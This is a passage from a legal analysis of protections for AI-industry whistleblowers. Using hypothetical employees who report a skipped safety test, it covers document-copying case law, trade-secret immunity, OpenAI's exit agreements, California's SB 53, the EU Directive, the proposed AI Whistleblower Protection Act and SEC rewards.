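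By contrast, courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, do not usually require the invoice, so A would have less need to copy it and a weaker excuse for doing so.

*Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011) shows that an employee who copies files indiscriminately can be held liable. Mary Cafasso believed that her employer, a defence contractor, was hiding inventions that its contracts required it to disclose to the government. After learning that the company was eliminating her job, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of its data, including trade secrets, messages with lawyers, sensitive government information and a patent application under a federal secrecy order. The company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won.

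Cafasso asked the Ninth Circuit to make a public policy exception for whistleblowers. The court left open whether one exists, but held that a relator who relied on it would have to show that taking the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue the claim. Cafasso could not justify taking so much. Her fraud case also failed, despite all that material. Her existing complaint did not identify any particular false statement, and the court considered the 733-page complaint she proposed far too long.

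A year later, in *United States ex rel. Ruhe v. Masimo*, a federal trial court in California protected employees who had been more selective. Former sales representatives accused the medical device maker Masimo of selling products that gave inaccurate readings, and attached internal documents to their complaint. Masimo asked the judge to strike the documents because the employees had signed confidentiality agreements. He refused, finding that they had limited themselves to documents relevant to the alleged fraud. Other trial courts have reached similar results, but one trial court's decision doesn't bind another, so A could not be certain of the same protection.

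Some courts also consider how the employee found a document and who received it. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), an employment discrimination case, the Sixth Circuit also considered whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking the company's privacy policy. B could often do so by writing down a log's name, location and date, which would let investigators request the right file. But the company might delete the file before they ask for it.

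An employee who wins on these points may still recover less money. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a secretary sued for age discrimination, and her employer then discovered that she had copied confidential papers. The Supreme Court let her suit continue but held that she would normally lose reinstatement and some back pay if the employer could show it would have fired her for the copying alone.

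### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law also applies to employees, even if they never signed a confidentiality agreement. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unreleased test results could qualify, and a model's training methods usually would. Wrongful disclosure can lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges.

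Since 2016, a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given employees immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A confidential tip to California's Attorney General would qualify. The immunity also covers secrets in a complaint that the employee files under seal, as relators under the False Claims Act must.

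The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, or warnings to officials about a danger that breaks no law. Nor does it protect an employee from liability for unlawfully accessing the information beforehand. It applies only to trade-secret law, so the company might still sue for breach of contract. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their staff. In a federal trade-secret suit, an employer that omitted it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee who signed the agreement.

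In practice, an employee may have to litigate for some time before benefiting from this protection. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents from the office. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report unlawful conduct. The judge refused to dismiss the company's claim at the start because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or whether he had taken them only for that purpose. An employee who took only a few relevant pages could probably answer those questions much sooner.

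### Privileged, classified and export-controlled files

A company's confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice are privileged, and an employee cannot give up that privilege on the company's behalf. Employees of an AI company are especially likely to run into this problem if lawyers review its safety reports and investigate its incidents. An email asking the legal department how to describe the missing test would probably be privileged, unless a judge found that the company had sought the advice to commit fraud. The fact that nobody ran the test is not privileged, even if managers told their lawyers about it.

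Using privileged or confidential legal material can end a suit. In *United States ex rel. Fair Laboratory Practices Associates v. Quest Diagnostics* (2013), one of the people suing had been general counsel of a company that Quest later bought. The Second Circuit held that he had revealed more of his former client's confidences than legal ethics allowed. It upheld the dismissal of the suit and the disqualification of his partners and their lawyers. He and his partners could not sue over the same conduct, though the government still could.

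Classified information is riskier still. The trade-secret immunity does not authorise anyone to remove it or show it to a lawyer who lacks security clearance, and filing a complaint under seal does not make it lawful to include it. An employee on a defence project would have to describe the problem without the classified details or report it to an official with the right clearance.

Export controls can apply even when nothing is sent abroad, because showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A relator's lawyer or technical expert may be a foreign citizen. The rules for AI models have also changed quickly, so an engineer could easily misjudge which files the current rules cover. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May it announced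 that it would rescind the rule.

### Test logs, messages, outputs and weights

An evaluation log records which version of a model the company tested and when, along with the questions, answers and scores. It is often the best evidence about a disputed test, and a few pages may be enough. A missing log is weaker evidence, for the same reasons that B's position is uncertain. A record showing that someone cancelled the computing time would be more useful, especially if it included that person's name.

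Internal messages are better evidence of what managers knew. "We can't ship on time if we run this" gives the reason for the cancellation, and "the agency will ask about it" links the cancellation to the sale. But a channel with hundreds of members may also contain legal advice, customers' details and unrelated research, so copying all of it would be closer to the copying in *Cafasso* than in *Masimo*.

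A model's outputs can prove that a danger is real, but they might also contain usable instructions for a biological weapon if a test asked for help with one. The False Claims Act case is about whether the developer ran the test and reported it honestly, so A could usually leave out the answers and give officials only the test's name, date and score.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards. A copy of the weights cannot be made safe to share by removing a few sensitive lines, as a log might be. The weights are also usually the developer's most valuable secret. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, companies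 could obtain a competitor's weights simply by hiring its employees.

Weights would prove little about a skipped test, because they do not record which tests a company ran. They would mainly help show which version the agency bought, or let an expert run the test later. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, can identify the version without revealing the weights. If B recorded the hash, investigators could later check whether the developer had preserved the same model. It is therefore hard to imagine why an employee would need to take the weights, and a court would probably find taking them harder to excuse than taking anything Cafasso took.

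### OpenAI's agreements and the complaint to the SEC

Confidentiality agreements became a public issue in AI in May 2024, when Vox reported on the exit papers OpenAI gave departing employees. A non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising the company, even using public information. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes one such refusal in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, risked equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After Vox's report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

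In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its employees. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The complaint, which the *Washington Post* made public, alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before employees could give confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

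The legal theory was plausible. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee the wording had silenced. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

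The SEC has not publicly announced any action over the OpenAI complaint, according to AIWI. This is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the agency normally keeps its investigations confidential and may close one without explanation. Five senators wrote to OpenAI about the agreements that July, and in August Senator Grassley asked the company about any SEC investigation and about OpenAI's changes to the agreements. In October OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which states that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI objects that the policy's promises against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

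AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic full marks in a safety index for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had published no such protection.

The law on these agreements has changed less than the companies' policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promises did not stop it or any other developer from proposing similar terms again. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make waivers of its own protections unenforceable. California already forbids employers to prevent staff from reporting legal violations to the government. Rule 21F-17 is narrower, covering only communications with the SEC about securities law. It would protect A's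 message to the SEC if the developer had also used the false safety report to raise money from investors, but not A's separate report to the Justice Department about the federal sale.

An employee released from a non-disparagement clause still has ordinary confidentiality duties. Kokotajlo wrote in May 2024 that he was not completely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined OpenAI.

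## Where an employee can report, and what each channel requires

A complaint to a manager, a tip to an authority or an interview with a journalist needs much less evidence than a fraud suit. An employee still has to choose the channel carefully, because each law against retaliation covers only some people, subjects and recipients. A law might protect A for describing the skipped test to one office but not for sending the same message to another.

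### What counts as a reasonable belief

Most American whistleblower laws protect a report that the employee reasonably believed, even if it turns out to be mistaken. The employee must honestly think that something is wrong, and a reasonable person with the same facts, training and experience must be able to think so too. California's phrase "reasonable cause to believe" means much the same.

In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), two company lawyers suspected that another firm had hidden a problem with a valuable patent before their employer bought the firm. They had not reached a definite conclusion when they raised it with their boss. The Ninth Circuit let their retaliation claim continue, reasoning that employees should not have to prove fraud before suggesting an investigation.

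A and B would probably meet this standard easily. C might too, but a judge would ask what an engineer in C's position should have considered. C's belief that the test could not have fitted into four weeks might be unreasonable if an internal page showed that the company had doubled its hardware and C never looked at it. C should first check the obvious innocent explanations and keep a dated note of the result.

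Some rules ask only for good faith, which means an honest belief, even a poorly founded one.

### California's two layers of protection

As enacted, the employee provisions of California's SB 53 protect only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests for dangerous capabilities would qualify, but a salesperson who discovers that a customer received a false safety report would not. Earlier drafts also included contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

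A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to break any law, but the model must be foreseeably likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that harmed many users one at a time would probably not qualify.

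Employees can make protected reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The office does not have to review the public's reports.

Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Under the state's Labor Code, the office must refer calls to a suitable authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. It does not have to investigate or tell the caller what happened. The annual reports due from 2027 will cover only reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. If C is not a covered employee, a tip from C might not appear in them, even if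 it led to an investigation.

Large developers must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it takes, so it needs a way to reply without learning who the employee is. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

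An employee may use this process to report an honest but weakly supported suspicion, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause. The ban also depends on who receives the report. It may not cover a report to a company lawyer who runs the channel, because the lawyer may be neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee. A court would probably avoid a reading that let companies punish people for using a process the law requires. Until a court rules on this, a safety engineer who is willing to be identified would be safer also sending a copy of the report to a manager.

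If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can also order temporary relief early in the case and must consider whether the punishment would make colleagues afraid to speak up.

Employees outside SB 53's definition can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a law and who tells a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that breaking SB 53 breaks California law, so section 1102.5 also protects any employee who reports an SB 53 violation. B and C could therefore safely report a false safety summary, but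 they would not be protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

The general statute, section 1102.5, also gives employees an advantage that SB 53 does not. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, although the employer can rebut the presumption. A covered employee reporting a violation therefore has reason to invoke both laws. Neither law generally protects independent contractors.

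In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nonetheless welcomes SB 53's internal reporting rules and its requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace. The title's criticism is fair for contractors and for staff who learn of a danger that breaks no law and falls outside their own job. It is too harsh for an employee reporting a breach of the Act, because the older statute provides most of the protection SB 53 lacks.

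### New York's portal

New York Attorney General Letitia James's 2026 appeal to AI workers is open to people in any job across the industry. Complaints through her office's secure portal are confidential but not necessarily anonymous, since the office may know a person's name and keep it from the company. The office does not have to open a case in response to a complaint.

Until the RAISE Act takes effect, a complaint would have to concern another law, such as New York's ban on deceptive business practices. A false public statement about a completed test could fall under that ban.

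Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, from retaliation. It covers reports of what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike SB 53, it does not require a risk of 50 casualties, so it protects warnings about dangers that break no law much more widely.

Before going to an authority, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger, and cases where the worker reasonably believes the supervisor would destroy evidence. Someone who goes straight to the portal should record why an exception applied.

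The portal may accept a complaint from an employee in California, but section 740 probably does not protect that employee. SB 53 does not list other states' attorneys general as recipients. California's general statute might protect the employee, because it refers broadly to government agencies.

### Congress and federal agencies

Anyone may write to a member of Congress about anything, including a danger that involves no illegal conduct. Congressional staff often accept anonymous information, but they don't have to act on it, and a member may publish it. Federal agencies also take tips about violations of the laws they enforce. The Federal Trade Commission would be a natural place to report a false public claim about testing, and the Justice Department would be a natural place to report a false claim made to a federal customer.

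No general federal law protects private-sector employees who make such reports, but 41 U.S.C. 4712 could help A, B and C because their company sells to the government. It bars federal contractors from punishing an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a legal violation related to a federal contract, or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Protected reports include those made to members of Congress, congressional committees, the agency's inspector general, officials who oversee the contract and managers responsible for dealing with misconduct. A similar law covers defence contractors, and both laws have exceptions for work involving intelligence agencies.

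This may avoid the problem that defeated Brook Jackson's retaliation claim in the vaccine case, because A would not have to mention fraud. A could simply warn a manager that releasing the untested model endangers the public. If the company punished A, A could complain to the inspector general within three years, and could usually sue if the agency denied relief or did not decide in time.

An inspector general's hotline usually allows anonymous tips, but anonymity makes it harder for an employee to show later that the employer knew about the report and punished them for it. At a small company, the details of a tip can also reveal who sent it. If five people attended the meeting where managers cancelled a test, an accurate description of that meeting would leave few suspects. An employee who reported a problem with the release schedule would be harder to identify, because many colleagues know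 the schedule.

### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models who want to report a suspected breach of the AI Act. They can write anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. Officials can ask questions and send progress updates through an encrypted inbox without learning the person's name.

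Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. They must have learned of the breach through work. People who report to an EU body such as the AI Office are protected on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

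The Directive defines protected information as "information, including reasonable suspicions, about actual or potential breaches". The definition also covers attempts to conceal a breach. The person must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. According to the preamble, people deserve protection if they raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence, but not if they pass on unsubstantiated rumours. C's calculation would probably qualify as a reasonable suspicion, but a remark C overheard in the canteen would not.

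The Directive generally does not cover a danger that involves no breach of law, although "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. This limit matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who sees managers ignore a serious danger may therefore be witnessing a breach.

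Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but employees may go directly to an authority. Companies and national authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, though an authority can take six months in justified cases. These deadlines do not formally bind the Commission, because the Directive is addressed to member states.

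The Directive also protects people who go to the press or post in public if they first reported to an authority, whether or not they also reported internally, and the authority took no appropriate action within the deadline. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because the authority may be colluding with the company.

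If an employer punishes someone who has reported, the employer must prove that it had another reason. A person who meets the Directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they reasonably thought doing so was necessary to expose the breach. American trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

These rights depend on national law implementing the Directive, so an employee may first need to check whether their country's statute already covers the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's tool, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against a California employer. SB 53 does not list a foreign authority as a recipient, and California's general statute protects reports of breaches of American law.

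### The press

OpenAI's exit papers put nearly $2 million of Daniel Kokotajlo's equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues say the company backed down because of media coverage, not the law. His case shows why an employee might go to a journalist instead of an office that can take months to reply.

Reporting to the media carries a much greater legal risk. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors who told a newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because the federal law on securities fraud protected reports to authorities, Congress and supervisors, but not to the media. SB 53 and the contractor statute also do not list journalists as recipients.

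Federal law can protect federal employees who disclose information directly to the public. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, which is too strong for federal employees. But the statute in *MacLean* covers civil servants, so it would not help someone at a private AI company.

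A journalist may promise to keep a source's name secret, and state law may support that promise. Neither stops the company from checking who opened the document the article quotes.

### Reports made as part of the job

Safety staff report problems every day, so a whistleblower's complaint can be hard to tell from ordinary work. An evaluator who writes that "the weapons test did not run" may be filling in a routine form. If the company later fires the evaluator, it may argue that it did not read the form as an accusation.

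That argument has worked under the False Claims Act. In the 2019 *KeyPoint* case, the Tenth Circuit let the former quality-control analyst pursue her fraud suit but rejected her retaliation claim, because reporting problems was part of her job and she had not done enough to show the company that she was trying to stop fraud. Employee A should therefore raise the suspected fraud in a separate message and, if possible, send it to someone outside the normal reporting chain.

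California's general statute removes most of this difficulty by protecting a disclosure even if making it is part of the employee's duties. SB 53 doesn't say this explicitly, but its definition of a covered employee should lead to the same result. The Act protects people whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so it would protect almost nobody if it excluded reports made as part of that job.

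Government evaluators can face a harder legal test than other civil servants. Capitol Releases describes decisions that require federal employees who report wrongdoing as part of their duties to prove "actual retaliation", while others need only show that the report was a contributing factor in the action taken against them. A bill from Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden would apply the contributing-factor test to both groups. The bill could help an evaluator at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but not one at a private developer.

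### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system. They could also report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if that failure breaks no law.

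The bill would protect employees who report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, supervisors or colleagues with authority to act. Employees would need only a reasonable belief in what they report. The bill has no exception for reports made as part of the job and does not mention the press.

The bill would protect employees from punishment, but it would give them no claim over the violation itself. If the developer fired A for reporting the skipped test, A could seek reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. A could not use the bill to penalise the developer for the false safety report or to make it run the test. The bill would not offer A a reward either, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

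An employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which involved the same burden of proof, the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

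An employee may have only 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, because the bill routes complaints through the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that sets that deadline. The six-year limit that Legal 500 describes applies to the court action. Unless Congress clarifies this, the department could reject a complaint from an employee who waited a year, leaving no clear way to reach the court.

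The bill would bar contracts from waiving the rights it grants or requiring arbitration first. This addresses one of the sponsor's main concerns, which is that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from approaching the government, as Sen. Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The office also says that 22 groups had endorsed the bill in a letter to the Senate committee responsible for it.

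#### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues published their suggested amendments in July 2026, on behalf of two nonprofit groups that support the bill. No senator appears to have formally offered them. The most important amendment would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that this wording would require an employee to prove both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure.

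They somewhat overstate the burden, since the employee would need only a reasonable belief on both points. But the wording could still hurt an employee who reports a danger the day they discover it, before the company has had a chance to respond badly. Deleting that wording would protect early warnings, which are the most useful kind.

Another amendment would cover violations of state AI laws. As drafted, the bill would protect an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 only if the same conduct also broke federal law or involved a serious danger. The groups would also extend protection to outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see a developer misreport results, but the developer could cut off the researcher's access without violating the bill because the researcher is neither its employee nor its contractor.

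Whether back pay includes equity can greatly change how much an employee recovers. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An engineer with that pay, half of it in equity, who lost a year's income would receive double back pay of $557,000 if a court counted only salary and $1,114,000 if it also counted equity. The amendment would expressly include equity.

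The groups also propose a 90-day presumption of retaliation, early court orders to keep people in their jobs, protection for visa holders and a ban on agreements that discourage reporting. Companies that retaliate could face a penalty of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue (up to $200 million for a developer earning $20 billion), and individual managers could face criminal charges. Another amendment would protect public disclosure of unclassified information under conditions similar to Europe's.

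The heavier penalties would probably make the bill harder to pass. Covering state-law violations and outside evaluators looks more urgent, because it would fill gaps that no deterrent can.

#### The attempt at passage and the bill's status

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking bills this way, including one on children's online safety, in the last week before the election campaign. Public accounts do not appear to identify who objected to Grassley's bill.

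The bill was still pending on 5 November, and there is no sign that it had passed by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless both chambers pass the bill by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also include whistleblower protection in a broader law that restricts state AI regulation. A House draft from June 2026 combined it with a three-year block on state laws governing model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that under a November summary from one of the bill's sponsors, more protective state laws would stand. If Congress displaced the duties in SB 53, employees would have fewer violations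 to report under California's general statute.

### The requirements compared

In the table, "how sure" means the belief an employee needs for legal protection. Anyone can send a tip without meeting that standard.

| Channel | Who may use it | What they may report | How sure | Anonymity | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 internal process | Covered employees of large developers | Catastrophic danger; breach of SB 53 | Good faith to use it; reasonable cause for protection | Yes | Monthly updates; quarterly reports to leadership |
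| California Attorney General under SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic danger; breach of SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Hotline confidential during initial review | Referral of hotline calls; annual statistics from 2027 |
| Government agency under California's general statute | Any employee | Breach of law | Reasonable cause | Depends on the agency | No general duty to act |
| New York Attorney General's portal | AI workers | Breach of law; serious public danger | Reasonable belief | Confidential | No duty to open a case |
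| Congress or inspector general under the contractor statute | Employees of federal contractors | Breach related to a contract; serious public danger | Reasonable belief | Often possible | No general duty to act on a tip |
| EU AI Office tool | People with a work connection to a model provider | Breach of the AI Act | Reasonable grounds, including for a suspicion | Yes | Follow-up through the secure inbox |
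| Public disclosure in the EU | People the Directive covers | Breach of the AI Act | Reasonable grounds, plus official inaction, urgent danger or a failed channel | Possible | Nothing |
| American press | Anyone | Anything, subject to secrecy duties | Usually no protection | By agreement with the journalist | Nothing |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violation; poor response to danger; security weakness | Reasonable belief | Not addressed | No duty to act on a tip |

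### Which step to take first

An employee who may later bring a qui tam suit should think about the order of these steps before taking any of them. An internal report can strengthen the suit by proving what managers knew. If A tells the head of sales in writing that nobody ran the test, and the company sends the agency another invoice the next day, the company will have difficulty claiming that the invoice was an honest mistake.

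But the same message also alerts managers, who could restrict A's access, let logs expire or report the problem to the government before A does. A colleague who hears about the complaint could also file first. An employee who fears any of these should speak to a lawyer before using the internal channel, and should not assume that a promised investigation will pause any legal deadline.

An early tip to the Justice Department helps an employee, especially C, qualify as an original source if the facts later become public, but it does not stop another employee from filing the first suit. Waiting too long to sue after the tip is also risky, because each payment the agency makes after learning the truth strengthens the argument that the test was not material.

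An employee who tips off the Justice Department and then signs a release of claims in a severance package could lose the right to bring a qui tam suit. In *United States ex rel. Green v. Northrop* (1995), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an employee's general release against a qui tam suit because the government had not known of the allegations when he signed it. Two years later, in *United States ex rel. Hall v. Teledyne Wah Chang*, the same court enforced a release because the government had already investigated the allegations.

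A tip to California's Attorney General or a senator could lead to publicity before the employee has informed the Justice Department. An employee who wants to approach either would preserve more options by sending the same information to the department first.

A press interview is the most dangerous first step, since the resulting article can trigger the public disclosure bar. Speaking to a reporter after filing can violate the seal on the complaint. In *State Farm v. United States ex rel. Rigsby* (2016), the relators' lawyer had told journalists about the sealed suit. The Supreme Court held that this did not require dismissal but left judges free to dismiss in a suitable case.

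For A, the safest order is usually to see a lawyer, give the Justice Department the evidence in writing, file under seal soon afterwards, and wait until the seal lifts before talking to the press. That order protects the suit better than it protects the public, so if the untested model might help someone build a weapon next week, A could go to the Justice Department and, the same day, alert an agency that can act on the danger, accepting that this might complicate the suit.

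## Rewards for tips under securities law and in proposals for AI

An employee can seek a reward without suing anyone by sending a tip to the SEC. A tip requires much less proof than a qui tam complaint, but the employee cannot continue the case if the SEC drops it.

In 2000 Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm and had no source inside Bernard Madoff's business, told the SEC that Madoff's returns could not be legitimate. One of his arguments was that the market did not contain enough options for the trading strategy Madoff claimed to use. C used the same kind of reasoning to calculate that a six-week test could not fit into four weeks. Markopolos was right and kept writing to the SEC for years, but the agency failed to stop the fraud, which continued until it collapsed in December 2008. Congress did not create the reward programme until 2010, so it came too late for Markopolos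 to be paid.

### What the SEC pays for

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency must pay informants between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects if their information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. If it collected $20 million from a developer, the informants would share $2 million to $6 million. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that an informant should get the full 30 percent if that comes to $5 million or less and the informant did not take part in the violation, delay unreasonably or interfere with the company's internal reporting.

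The award is a percentage of the money collected, not of the amount ordered. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received no payment at the time because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

The programme covers violations of securities law, so a breach of California's SB 53 would not qualify on its own. A, B and C would need evidence that the developer used the false safety report to deceive investors, for example by including it in the documents for a funding round. The developer need not be listed on a stock exchange. But the SEC would have to show that a reasonable investor would have cared about the missing test, much as a relator must show that it mattered to a federal customer.

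An informant who is denied an award can appeal to a federal court, but cannot appeal the size of an award between 10 and 30 percent.

### Independent knowledge and independent analysis

An informant must provide "original information" drawn from their "independent knowledge" or "independent analysis". *Other definitions*, the text of the rule on the government's eCFR site, defines independent knowledge as factual information that does not come from public sources. An informant can get it from experiences, observations or communications at work. B's logs would qualify. So would something a colleague told C over lunch, because the rule does not require the informant to have seen the violation.

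Independent analysis can start from public facts, but the informant must examine and evaluate them in a way that "reveals information that is not generally known or available to the public". Collecting press cuttings about a company would not meet that test, but showing that its published figures contradict each other might.

Under guidance from the SEC (2020), the analysis must give the agency some insight beyond what its staff could reasonably see in the public material themselves. One way to do this is to combine several sources that an ordinary person could not easily find or use without special knowledge, unusual effort or substantial cost. Together, the sources must support a strong inference of a violation that the SEC could not reasonably have drawn from any one of them.

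C's calculation might or might not satisfy this. If the developer's safety report gives the length of the test and its website gives the training and release dates, the SEC could say that its own staff could have done the same subtraction. C would have a stronger case if C used technical papers to estimate how much hardware the test needs and showed that the company could not have had enough. As an employee, C may also know how much hardware the company had reserved. That would be independent knowledge, and C could submit it with the analysis.

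Publicity is less of an obstacle to an SEC award than to a qui tam suit. The SEC's rule excludes information that comes *exclusively* from an allegation in a court or administrative hearing, a government report or the news media, unless the informant was a source for it. An employee who reads about the skipped test in a newspaper and then finds the gap in the logs could still qualify. If the SEC already knows something about the matter, the employee's information must materially add to what it knows.

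The test for an award is stricter. Under the eCFR's text, a tip must be specific, credible and timely enough to make the staff open or reopen an investigation, or look into different conduct in a current one. The resulting case must also be based at least partly on what the informant reported. If the staff are already investigating the same conduct, the tip must contribute significantly to the investigation's success. C could therefore earn an award by supplying only the first suspicion, if investigators then found A and obtained the proof. In a private suit, C would need much of that proof before seeing any of the company's files.

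Several people can share an award, which the SEC divides mainly by how significant and how early each contribution was. The order of filing still matters, but C's tip would not exclude A the way C's qui tam suit could. An employee who first reports internally, or to another authority such as a state attorney general, is also treated as having reported to the SEC on that earlier date if the same information reaches the SEC within 120 days. A could complain to a manager in March, go to the SEC in June, and still count as having reported before someone who wrote to the SEC in April.

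An employee who waits to be asked may lose the reward, however. A tip is not voluntary if the SEC, Congress, another federal authority or a state attorney general has already asked that employee about the subject as part of an investigation. An OpenAI employee whom California's investigators had interviewed about it would probably be too late, unless the employee had already volunteered the information to one of those authorities. Bonta's public appeal for information should not disqualify later tips, because he did not direct it to any particular person.

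### Lawyers, auditors and compliance staff

People whose job is to find violations often cannot claim a reward. When the SEC (2010) proposed its rules, it worried that rewards would tempt lawyers, independent auditors and compliance staff to use what they learned through their positions. It focused on these groups because they have professional duties and are critical to making companies obey the law.

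The final rule excludes information from privileged communications with lawyers and information that lawyers obtain while representing a client, unless professional rules let a lawyer disclose it. It also excludes what employees learn because their main duties involve compliance or internal audit, what outside investigators learn on the job, and what accountants learn during a legally required audit. Officers and directors cannot claim a reward for misconduct that someone else reported to them or that they learned of through the company's own compliance process, but they may claim one for misconduct they discovered in other ways.

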